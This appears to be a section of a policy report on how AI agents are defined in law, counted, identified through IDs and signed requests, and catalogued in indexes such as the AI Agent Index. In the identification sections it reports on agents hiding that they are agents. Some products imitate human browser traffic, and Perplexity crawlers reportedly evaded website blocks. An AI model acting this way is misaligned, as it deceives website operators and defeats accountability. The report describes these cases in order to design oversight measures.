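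The idea that regulators draw the line at Level 4 has much less support. Osmond and Jego survey eleven frameworks, and none of the definitions they quote sets a numbered threshold. The European Data Protection Supervisor and a report for the European Commission come closest, because they reserve "agentic AI" for several agents working together. Singapore's framework has a category for systems that run without human oversight, but the edition Osmond and Jego cite dates from 2020 and doesn't define agentic AI. New Zealand's guidance describes a system that performs tasks autonomously by "designing its workflow and using available tools", which a single agent can do.

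A system that falls outside one of these definitions can still be covered by the law. Many of the eleven texts are guidance, and Osmond and Jego acknowledge that existing laws generally regulate agents under broader terms such as "AI system". In the EU, the same duties would normally apply to a Level 3 agent and a Level 5 agent with the same use. Autonomy does carry some weight in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The ordinary duties still apply to a model that isn't classified this way.

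The argument also fits awkwardly with the rest of *Mind the Gap*, which rejects levels of autonomy as a fallacy, though Osmond and Jego may be using the regulators' vocabulary to criticise it. Their own definition has gaps too. It describes an agentic system as one that works with "minimal human intervention once objectives are set" and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this excludes both a coding agent that asks before every command and an agent whose developer added no guardrails, although regulators would probably want to cover the second most of all.

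Their warning is still useful to anyone designing a register. Suppose a register admitted only agents at L4 or above on Feng and colleagues' scale, and rated each product by its default settings. The browser agent, which stops only before payment, would qualify. The coding agent would not qualify if the programmer had to approve every command, because that would put it at L1, even though a single approved command could delete a database. Developers could keep other agents off the register by adding an approval button that most users click without reading. Rating each product at its most autonomous setting, as Staufer and colleagues did, removes much of the incentive to do this.

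### AI agents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act doesn't use the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the European Commission considered adding agentic concepts through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, but decided against it. The Commission considers the existing categories sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and the model and its interface together make up an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply.

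The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities therefore apply to agents. Further duties depend mostly on use. An agent that books flights would not normally be high-risk, but the same model and scaffold normally would be if an employer used them to screen job applicants. The law firm Steptoe points out that other EU laws also apply, including those on personal data, cybersecurity, consumer protection and defective products.

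The transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Paragraph 31 of the July guidelines on these rules is entirely about agents. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) correctly reports "specific wording directed at AI agents", but SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), a summary for technology lawyers, doesn't mention agents.

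The paragraph applies to agents that can interact with the people instructing them, or with anyone else they meet while carrying out a task. Its examples include making bookings, managing correspondence and negotiating contracts. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. So if the Lisbon booking agent emails a hotel about a late arrival, it should identify itself as an AI agent and name the traveller.

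Providers often can't know in advance whether an agent will deal with people. In that case, the European Commission expects the agent to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is "reasonably likely". Conventus Law and the law firm William Fry give the trigger as "reasonably foreseeable" contact, apparently from the draft, so the final wording may be slightly narrower. Agents should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

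Article 50(1) covers four of the seven invented products: the search chatbot, the coding agent, the browser agent and the refund bot. The same four pass the interface study's test, probably because both depend on whether a person deals directly with the system. The coding agent's provider may not need to tell programmers anything, since Mishcon de Reya lists AI code assistance among the interactions that are too obvious to require a notice. The guidelines exclude code completion by name, and the invoice process and the trading program fall outside because they don't converse with anyone. Both of these move money, but leaving them out is reasonable for a rule against deception, since nobody could mistake them for a person.

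The duty to name whoever the agent acts for is harder to fit into a law without a category for agents. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name whoever the agent acts for comes from a paragraph about "AI agents" that doesn't define the term. If the search chatbot could email the author of a web page, for instance, its provider might reasonably wonder whether that duty applies.

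The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were not in force when the duties began. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved the text but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's page for the document, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now lists the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

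### Bills and policies that name agents

California came close to defining agentic AI in law in 2026. SB 1106 passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0, and no organisation registered opposition. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote that it would be the first US state or federal law to define agentic AI. The bill required little of developers. It would have required the state's emergency office to consider agentic AI when recommending protections for critical infrastructure, and it would have added agentic systems to an existing inventory of software that state agencies use.

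On 13 August, the Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill. The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, which represents the state's counties, describes bills that failed to advance at that stage as "effectively dead". The bill's definition also still needed work, because its list of ways to act in the world ends with "operating outside its own" and is missing the noun that should follow.

US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June. The bill concerns competition and would let people use AI agents of their choice on platforms such as Amazon and Google. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* cites law professor Ellen Goodman, who calls it the first draft federal law aimed directly at the power of AI agents.

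The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment and makes decisions towards a defined goal with minimal human oversight. The system may act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives". Because the description includes preestablished rules, even the fixed invoice process could qualify. Such a law would give companies a reason to call their products agents, because the label would bring access to platforms.

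China has gone further in policy, though not by statute. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as key forms of AI products and services. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* interprets the guidelines as a shift from earlier rules, which concentrated on generative AI, to governing agentic AI in its own right.

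### General rules or a separate category

A legislator who wants to prevent harm may not need to decide what an agent is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes this view, arguing that a provider should start by listing the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than by classifying its architecture. Each action can trigger particular laws. For the refund bot, reading a customer's record raises questions of data protection, and chatting with the customer triggers the transparency rules, whether or not anyone calls the bot an agent.

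Rules of this kind leave little to gain from relabelling a product. They should also last longer, since developers can change how they build agents without changing what the agents do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly argues that definitions should focus on "what a system does, rather than how it does it". It calls the definition in the June version of SB 1106 "neither simple nor broad", and says nobody should have to answer highly technical questions about a product's design to find out whether a law covers it.

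The first argument for a separate category is that general rules may fit agents badly. Osmond and Jego object that the AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose, while an agent finds ways to reach its goal that its developer couldn't foresee. They also think the Act's division between providers, who develop systems, and deployers, who use them, fails when a deployer takes someone else's model, adds a loop and connects it to a live database. The July guidelines partly answer this second objection, because they make a company the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one and puts it into service under its own name. The objection about purpose is more serious, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives it some support, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A supporter of the Act could reply that the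 requirements are meant to keep such agents off the market.

Some rules also make sense only for software that acts for someone. For example, a spam filter has no principal to name, and a tool that only suggests code doesn't need a right of access to Amazon. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote SB 1106, argued that without a separate definition the legislature could regulate some tools too heavily and others too lightly. A government that wants to know how many agents it uses also has to define them, even if none of its safety rules depend on the answer.

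The main danger of a general-purpose legal definition is that legislators reuse it in other laws. California's definition of artificial intelligence took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. The committee's solution is to start with a broad definition and narrow it in each law, since narrowing is usually easier than expanding. This also suits a register, provided that entries include the facts people need to narrow the list themselves. If a provider has listed its agent's actions, connections and permissions, officials have most of what they need to apply any of the four tests, and can reapply them when a definition changes.

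## What counts as one agent, and how agents can be identified

Two organisations can apply the same definition to the same software and report very different numbers of agents if one counts products and the other counts running copies. Whoever compiles a register therefore has to decide whether each entry is a product, a running copy or some other unit. Recognising which entry an agent belongs to when it visits someone else's website is a separate problem.

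### One platform, five totals

Suppose an insurance company buys a platform for building agents. The vendor supplies 12 templates, such as one for answering customers' emails and one for chasing missing documents. Staff have turned these into 200 configurations by adding their own instructions, accounts and spending limits. Together the configurations run 5,000 times a day, and each run starts four sub-agents, which are agents that another agent creates to do part of its work.

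The company has 1, 12, 200, 5,000 or 25,000 agents, depending on what counts as one agent. The last figure is 5,000 × (1 + 4), since each run involves one main agent and four sub-agents. If a programmer split the work among eight sub-agents instead, this figure would rise to 45,000, even though the company would handle the same number of claims.

| Unit | Number in the example | What it helps people do |
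|---|---|---|
| Model | 1, if every agent uses the same one | find all the systems that share a model's flaw |
| Product | 1 | compare developers and their safety practices |
| Template | 12 | correct a fault in every configuration made from it |
| Deployment | 200 | find who is responsible and what the agent may do |
| Instance | 5,000 a day | investigate a particular incident |
| Sub-agent | 20,000 a day | trace a mistake within one run |

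If the email template doesn't check who is asking, every configuration made from it could send a customer's address to a stranger. The vendor then needs to know which of the 200 configurations came from that template. A customer whose address leaked needs the record of one run, and perhaps of the sub-agent that looked up the file.

The deployment is usually the best unit for a register meant to assign responsibility. Each of the 200 configurations has an owner and a set of permissions, and 200 entries are few enough to keep up to date. A list of instances would be a log rather than a register, because it would grow by more than 1.8 million entries a year. The register would still need a rule about duplicates, since a manager who copies one configuration for each of 50 branch offices adds 49 entries but no new kind of risk.

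Counting products requires similar rules. For their AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues combined a company's ready-made agent and its tool for building agents into one entry if the two had comparable uses, but listed them separately if they had different audiences. The US federal inventory counts use cases instead.

### Swarms and shared goals

Some groups of agents are hard to divide into individual agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with several small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the first agent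 and its copies were one agent or 18.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a system or group of systems with a stable set of goals. They think the law will need both. People can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do, so in their view the law should also penalise the agents, for example by taking money they need for their tasks.

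Such a penalty works only if it falls on the right system. They compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one achieves nothing. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and one in the second, so the number of agents depends on what the twins want.

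This argument assumes that software will respond to penalties much as companies do. Arbel and colleagues say this is a claim about behaviour, not consciousness, and offer a simulation in which language models adapt to legal incentives. But they admit that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, so a register's compilers would struggle to count agents this way. Thin identity is enough for the airline in the stolen-card example to know whom to sue.

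To avoid having to count the software, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, called an "A-corp", that people would own and AI systems would run. An action would bind the company only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the owners' names would be on record. A register could then list companies, regardless of how many copies of the software each one ran. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, so this would need legislation.

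### When a changed agent becomes a new one

Suppose one of the insurer's agents can pay claims of up to 200 euros. Over a year, the vendor replaces the agent's model, a programmer gives it a tool for emailing repair firms, a manager rewrites its instructions, and the finance department raises its limit to 20,000 euros. After any of these changes, someone could reasonably say the company has a new agent.

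*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests rules for some of these cases. Its identifier has two parts, one for the system (a model and the software that runs it) and one for the instance. A new model changes the system part, so ChatGPT running GPT-4 was a different system from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) also produces a new system identifier, linked to the old one.

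One approach assigns identifiers to individual instances. A saved conversation keeps its identifier when a user reopens it, because what happened earlier still affects how the system behaves. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to the history they share. An instance made by merging two others also gets a new identifier, since the originals may continue separately.

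These rules would miss the change that matters most to the insurer, which is raising the limit. That leaves the model, tools and instructions as they were, but makes the largest possible mistaken payment a hundred times bigger. The email tool lets the agent contact strangers for the first time. A new prompt may be trivial if it makes the greeting more polite, or serious if it tells the agent to stop asking for receipts.

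Arbel and colleagues compare gradual change in an agent to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after sailors replace its planks one by one. A register can work without an answer. An aircraft keeps its tail number while mechanics replace its parts, and the number links to its maintenance history. Similarly, a register could give each deployment a permanent number and add a dated version whenever its model, tools, permissions or important instructions change. A separate entry would make sense when another organisation takes over the agent or the agent's purpose changes, because readers would then have new people to contact or new risks to consider.

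This record depends on vendors announcing their changes, which they don't always do fully. Chan, Kolt and colleagues write that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes a system's tests and risks.

### How an agent identifier works

A register entry is of little use to an airline that can't match the agent on its website to that entry. Existing labels don't do this well. A user account shows which customer is responsible but not which of the customer's agents is acting, and the password-like token a program uses for one service doesn't identify it to another.

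*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an ID that combines an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, with attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to them. On the Lisbon trip, the scheme could work like this:

1. The user opens a new session. The company that runs the agent creates an identifier such as "tripagent7:48213", in which the first part names the system and the second part names this instance.
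2. The company adds attributes. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest the system card, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agent that started this one or that this one has started.
3. When the agent asks the airline for a ticket, the scaffold sends the ID along with the request.
4. The airline's software checks that nobody altered the ID on the way, forged it in the company's name, or copied a genuine ID onto a different agent. An encrypted connection prevents the first fraud and a digital signature exposes the second. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the particular request.
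5. The airline stores the ID with the booking. If the agent starts to flood the site with faulty requests, the airline can block it and alert the company, which can find the session and stop it.

These checks establish only who wrote the ID, so its contents may still be wrong. For example, an honest company may link to an outdated system card. An auditor could add a certificate that nobody has hijacked the agent through prompt injection, but might have to read the user's whole session to be sure.

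*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) leaves more of the design open, including which outputs carry an identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. A notice that "an AI agent sent this" may be enough for an email about breakfast times, but a bank would probably want to know which agent is moving money.

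The proposal would attach an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could describe the underlying system, including test results and previous incidents. It could also list the instance's tools, permissions and goals, record whether a user or another agent started it, and name the people and companies involved, from the developer to the user. The proposal would require more detail for riskier activities, because collecting all this information is intrusive and interpreting it takes expertise.

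Links between agents matter most when one agent delegates to another. In an example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a criminal's agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies and tells each one to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

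Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that IDs might only save the police time in this example, because the police could already trace the calls through internet addresses. A user can also easily break the links by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand. Chan, Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A company can record the sub-agents that its own software starts, but it may not recognise one that its agent sets up through a competitor.

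### Signed requests and what 30 agents show

Most websites rely on weaker evidence. A browser or other program sends a line of text called a user-agent string with each request to identify itself, but any program can send the same line. The website also sees an IP address, which identifies the network connection. If an AI company publishes the addresses its agents use, the website can check the address against that list. Addresses are harder to fake, but they identify only the company, and they don't help if an agent runs on the user's own laptop.

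The technical standard RFC 9421 describes how to sign a web request. The company keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. For each request, its software uses the secret key to calculate a code from chosen parts of the request, such as the website's address and the time. The website checks the code with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed those parts or signed with a different key, so an impostor can't pass as the company just by using its name.

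Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 products in their Index, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six explicitly used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their requests looked like a person's. At least 17 of the 30 did neither. More than six may imitate human traffic, since developers have little reason to disclose this in the public documents behind the Index.

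For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues also found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. The EU's transparency duties now call for such disclosure in many cases, but the recipient's software can't verify a sentence in an email saying that an AI sent it.

A signature from ChatGPT Agent confirms that a request came from that product. Unlike a full ID, it doesn't by itself show which session sent the request, who the user is, or whether the user agreed to the purchase. The airline can tell which company to call, but that company would still have to find the right session in its own logs.

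Disputes with Perplexity show why websites want more than published user-agent strings. Perplexity publishes these strings, but Cloudflare reported undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and so need not obey robots.txt, a file in which websites tell automated visitors what to leave alone. This is a reasonable argument for letting agents in, but a weaker one for letting them hide that they are agents, since a human assistant can say who they work for and still do the task.

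### Work on standards in 2026

Austin Mayron, acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said at a panel on 20 February 2026 that the centre had started an AI agent standards initiative that week (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance*, 2026). The centre is part of NIST, which develops voluntary standards and doesn't regulate.

The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The insurer could use both a permanent identity for each deployment and a temporary one for each run.

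The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference page that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST staff have also written blog posts on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agentic AI a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for the systems that manage agents' identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

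By late 2026, NIST had moved from questions to design principles, but these were still some way short of a standard that an airline could require. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported Doug Cossa's statement that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

Payment companies may move faster on identifying agents because fraud costs them money directly. At the February panel, Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard described the company's "know your agent" rule, under which it verifies that an agent is legitimate. Mastercard also requires that the consumer has authorised each purchase, which a signed request alone wouldn't show.

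### The privacy objection

If agents do more of people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records of what the agents did will also reveal more about those people's lives. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that websites could follow an ID from one service to the next, much as they use cookies to follow browsers. Tracking a long-lived assistant would reveal the most. Governments could force AI companies to hand over the list that connects IDs to customers, and attackers could steal it. Companies might also add information about users to predict fraud, and then unfairly turn some of them away.

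One reply is that an agent can be traceable without being publicly named. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. As with Hadfield and colleagues' neutral third party, the name can stay hidden from the airline, which might learn only that a real person is behind the booking.

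In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues also propose limits on how much anyone can see. An official who wants to know how many agents trade shares needs only totals. An investigator could get records with the names removed, and could ask for a particular user's name after showing a compelling need. The paper would also restrict any ID requirement to settings where agents can do serious harm, such as those involving large payments or contact with people.

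These measures protect users from curious websites better than from whoever holds the list. They also leave a conflict between registers and privacy, because a register works best with permanent identifiers, but an identifier that changes with every task is harder to track. The conflict is mild for the insurer's claims agent, which doesn't act for a private individual, and much more serious for a personal assistant that books medical appointments. A register could reasonably give permanent public identifiers to agents deployed by organisations and temporary ones to individuals' agents.

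### Agents whose operators won't cooperate

Anyone can run an open-source agent on a private computer, with no AI company to issue an ID. Criminals have a reason to avoid labels, and Arbel and colleagues point out that people who know they could be liable for an agent's mistakes would also prefer that nobody could trace the agent to them. They add that starting another copy of an AI system is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity.

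Chan, Ezell and colleagues reply that agents need other people's services to get much done. A bank could refuse transfers from agents without a recognised identifier. Companies that rent out computing power could ask customers who run agents on a large scale to show that they use identifiers or similar measures. Courts or regulators could take compliance into account when deciding how far a user is liable.

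Strict rules of this kind could shut out hobbyists and small firms that run their own agents, or push them towards a few large AI companies. Both 2024 papers suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. A similar body could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents.

An agent can avoid the check by using the ordinary website as a person would, which is a harder problem. Six products in the Index already look like normal browsers, and another, Browser Use, advertises browsing "like a human". Tests meant to tell people from software become less reliable as AI improves. A bank can demand proof of human identity for large transfers, but few people would accept that for reading the news. Someone with a valid ID could also lend it or pass on what the agent bought.

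Identifiers become more useful against uncooperative operators as more honest operators adopt them. Suppose a website receives 10,000 requests from agents, of which 100 are malicious and unsigned. If 3% of the honest requests are signed, 9,603 are not, and only about 1 in 100 unsigned requests is malicious. If 95% of the honest requests are signed, only 495 are not, and about 1 in 6 unsigned requests is malicious. Even then, blocking every unsigned agent would mostly hurt honest users. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend letting agents without IDs continue to use services, though perhaps at a slower rate.

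## Catalogues compiled by researchers

Researchers can't require anyone to register an agent, so their catalogues depend on what developers publish or agree to disclose when asked. The best-known catalogue, the AI Agent Index, lists 67 systems in its first edition and 30 in its second, although developers released many new agents in the year between them.

### The first edition

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) described 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they searched the web, the academic literature, leaderboards for common agent benchmarks, and existing lists such as the web directory AIAgentsList.com. They used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency as a loose guide. In practice, a system had to be meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which could already search the web and summarise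 what it found. IBM's watsonx and several customer-service products did not meet this standard.

Fifty of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. Companies developed 49 of the 67, and academic groups developed the other 18. Academic groups released their code much more often, for 16 of their 18 systems compared with 17 of the companies' 49. Both groups published little about safety. Only 13 systems had a public safety policy, and developers had published results from internal safety evaluations for five systems and from external ones for six.

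About half of the systems first appeared in the second half of 2024, and Casper and colleagues concluded that developers were releasing agents at an increasing rate. They are probably right, but the Index may exaggerate the increase because it left out systems that were obsolete by the end of 2024, and older systems had had more time to become obsolete.

### Why the second edition is shorter

Staufer and colleagues published the second edition in the proceedings of FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They asked research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the most significant agents, and in one prompt they told the tool to "focus on those used by many people or from notable companies". They compared the results with other lists, including the first edition and AIAgentsList.com, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. Thirty of the 95 candidates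 met the entry rule.

The rule's impact criteria favoured large companies. A little-used agent from Microsoft could qualify on its developer's value alone, while one from a small company usually had to be popular. Staufer and colleagues measured popularity partly by estimating the number of searches for each product's five most popular terms. They acknowledge that this favours consumer products, because people rarely search by name for an agent that their employer has built into its office software.

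The practicality criteria exclude domain-specific agents and internal systems, including any unreleased ones that AI companies use for research. They also exclude tools that need engineering, such as code libraries for building agents.

The number of entries fell from 67 to 30 because of these changes to the rule, not because there were fewer agents. The first edition included many specialised programming agents and academic projects, but every product in the second comes from a company. The first edition also made an exception for Project Mariner, a browser agent that Google had announced but not yet released widely. It was a candidate for the second edition but didn't make the final list. IBM's watsonx was left out of the first edition because it was too much like a chatbot, but watsonx Orchestrate appears in the second.

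Staufer and colleagues wanted to cover fewer products in more detail, so they raised the number of fields per entry from 33 to 45. The second edition still has fewer fields in total (1,350, compared with 2,211). Only nine fields stayed the same, which limits direct comparisons between the two editions.

The front page of the AI Agent Index still lists the 2025 edition as current. Both editions describe the market as of 31 December, so a 2026 edition would probably not appear before early 2027. Until then, the Index can't cover later releases such as ChatGPT Work or OpenAI's dots.

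### Filling in 1,350 fields

Seven of the nine authors filled in the second edition's fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each took a group of fields for all 30 products, so the same person judged, for example, every product's safety measures. At least one other annotator reviewed each answer. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 fields, or under 3%, and resolved them through discussion. This is a weaker check than having two people fill in each field separately, since a reviewer who has seen an answer may be more inclined to accept it.

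They then used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, to look for errors. For each field, the model searched for primary sources and produced its own answer, with links and a confidence rating. A person compared the model's answer with the existing one and checked the sources before changing anything.

Staufer and colleagues emailed the companies on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded in some form, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The response rate for the first edition was 36%. Staufer and colleagues attribute the difference to the academic groups in the first edition, which replied more often, though the holidays may also have lowered the later rate.

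They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps were largest in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 answers were missing:

| Type of product | Products | Safety fields without information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

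If these 135 gaps are all among the 227, only 92 (about 8%) of the other 1,110 fields lack information. It was therefore much easier to find out what a product costs or which model it uses than whether anyone had tested its safety. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

Many companies publish safety tests of a language model but not of the agent they build with it. An agent with access to a payment tool, for example, can fail in ways that a test of its model wouldn't reveal. According to the website of the AI Agent Index, 13 of the 30 products had "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of these had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

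The Index also contains some inconsistencies. Staufer and colleagues count four products with an agent-specific system card in one passage and two in another. They treat Browser Use as a browser agent when they discuss autonomy, but the website lists it as an enterprise product. These are small errors in a large dataset, but a journalist or regulator who relies on an entry should check the archived sources that come with it.

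### "None found" and "none"

In the second edition, "none found" means the annotators found no public information. "None" means they confirmed that something doesn't exist, and "not applicable" means the field isn't relevant to the product.

A company with nothing good to report has little reason to answer the researchers' email. If a company never had its agent tested by outsiders and publishes nothing on the subject, its entry reads "none found", the same as the entry for a company that hired outside testers and kept the results private. If the untested company replies and admits that no testing took place, its entry changes to "none", which looks worse.

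Because so few companies sent substantive comments, the gaps mostly reflect what developers disclose, not what they do. For example, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, though some of those developers have probably run tests. Only one of the five products from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but the others may have unpublished ones.

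Missing information is still useful evidence. A hospital choosing between two agents can't rely on test results it isn't allowed to see, whatever the reason for the secrecy. A regulator could use a pattern of gaps to decide what companies should have to disclose.

If people treat the number of completed fields as a measure of safety, developers may publish vague documents just to fill in more fields. Casper and colleagues feared this and chose not to make the first edition a scorecard. The second edition doesn't rank products either, although Staufer and colleagues name those with the most and least safety information.

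### Other public catalogues

AIAgentsList.com listed over 600 "agentic" systems and products when Staufer and colleagues consulted it. The quotation marks are theirs, and the directory's title refers to "AI Tools & Autonomous Agents", so some entries may be assistants or tools for building agents.

A newer catalogue, presented in *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), covers 50 agents. The researchers scan a catalogue of language models and GitHub's trending projects every six hours, then check the candidates by hand. An agent qualifies if outside developers can use it, at least one public source provides data about it, and it is mainly for tasks with several steps. These criteria admit many products that the Index excludes, such as GitHub Copilot, the programming tool Cursor and the agent-building framework LangGraph. The catalogue also includes "Claude MCP", although MCP, the Model Context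 Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and not an agent.

AgentPulse combines benchmark results, adoption, public opinion and the health of each software project into a single score, so it needs a number for each even where information is missing. An agent without published benchmark results receives a neutral 0.5 out of 1, while one without a public code repository, downloadable package or marketplace listing receives 0 for adoption. Gao and colleagues warn that these zeros reflect the limits of their data, not the quality of the agents.

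OpenAI's Codex ranks second among 11 agents on a programming benchmark but fourth on the combined score, because Gao and colleagues found no public repository for it and gave it 0 for adoption. Yet Staufer and colleagues list Codex among seven products whose developers have published the code of the agent's framework. The two teams may have looked at different versions of Codex, but "none found" would still have been more informative than a zero, which suggests that nobody uses it.

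Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on AIRQ, a security review that covered 100 agents in the second quarter of 2026 and found that agents for coding and operating computers were the most exposed to attack. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers had made for agents and shared in public MCP repositories. Tools for software development made up 67% of them. This gives a broad view of what agents could do, but the number of agents can't be worked out from it, since one agent may use dozens of tools and some tools may have no users.

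The largest list comes from self-registration. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains between January and May 2026 and found that most were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created almost half of the registrations, and one transaction created 182 at once.

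Xiong and colleagues checked how many entries might lead to a working agent by looking for a valid registration file and at least one service endpoint, an address where others can reach the agent. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both. Across the three, that is roughly 12,000 entries, or 7%. The number of working agents could be lower still, because they call these endpoints "live" in their summary but only "declared" in the main text.

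| Catalogue | What it counts | Number | Data as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, first edition | named systems | 67 | December 2024 |
| AI Agent Index, second edition | products | 30 | December 2025 |
| AIAgentsList.com | AI tools and agents | over 600 | 2025 |
| AgentPulse | products and frameworks | 50 | 2026 |
| Stein | tools for agents | 177,436 | February 2026 |
| ERC-8004 | registrations | over 170,000 | May 2026 |

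### What broad and narrow lists can support

A broad list with little information about each entry is useful for finding out what exists. A company can check whether anyone already sells an agent for its industry, and a researcher can look for candidates to study. If the entries are consistent, readers can also use the list to estimate proportions, such as Stein's figure for software development. But the list's length is poor evidence of how many agents people use, as the blockchain placeholders show, and a buyer can't learn from it how a developer tests its product.

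The AI Agent Index is a narrow list with detailed entries, so readers can compare what OpenAI and Perplexity disclose about their browser agents and see which facts are hard to find for almost every product. However, its percentages apply only to the 30 products it covers. Other agents on the market could well have larger gaps in disclosure, because prominent developers have more staff to write safety documents and more critics to satisfy.

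*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a similar limitation because it relies on public disclosures of failures. It explains that one research site supplied the largest share of its records, that vendors with good disclosure programmes look worse, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. Its counts therefore can't show how often agents fail or which vendor is the riskiest.

Researchers with direct access to the products can describe them in more depth. In their profiles of platforms for a large bank, Ali and colleagues mark some statements as "documented" and others as "observed". For example, they class Google's tools for building teams of agents as documented, and its demonstration of such a team, the strongest they saw, as observed. The AI Agent Index has few such observations because its annotators didn't test how the agents behaved.

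Casper and colleagues advised future researchers to choose either breadth or depth. Filling in 45 fields for all 600 entries in AIAgentsList.com would mean 27,000 answers, 20 times as many as in the second edition. Researchers could compromise by removing the entries that aren't agents, choosing 30 of the rest at random, and studying those in detail. Percentages from such a sample would apply to all the remaining entries, with a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points. But a random sample could easily miss ChatGPT, which affects more people than most of the other entries combined.

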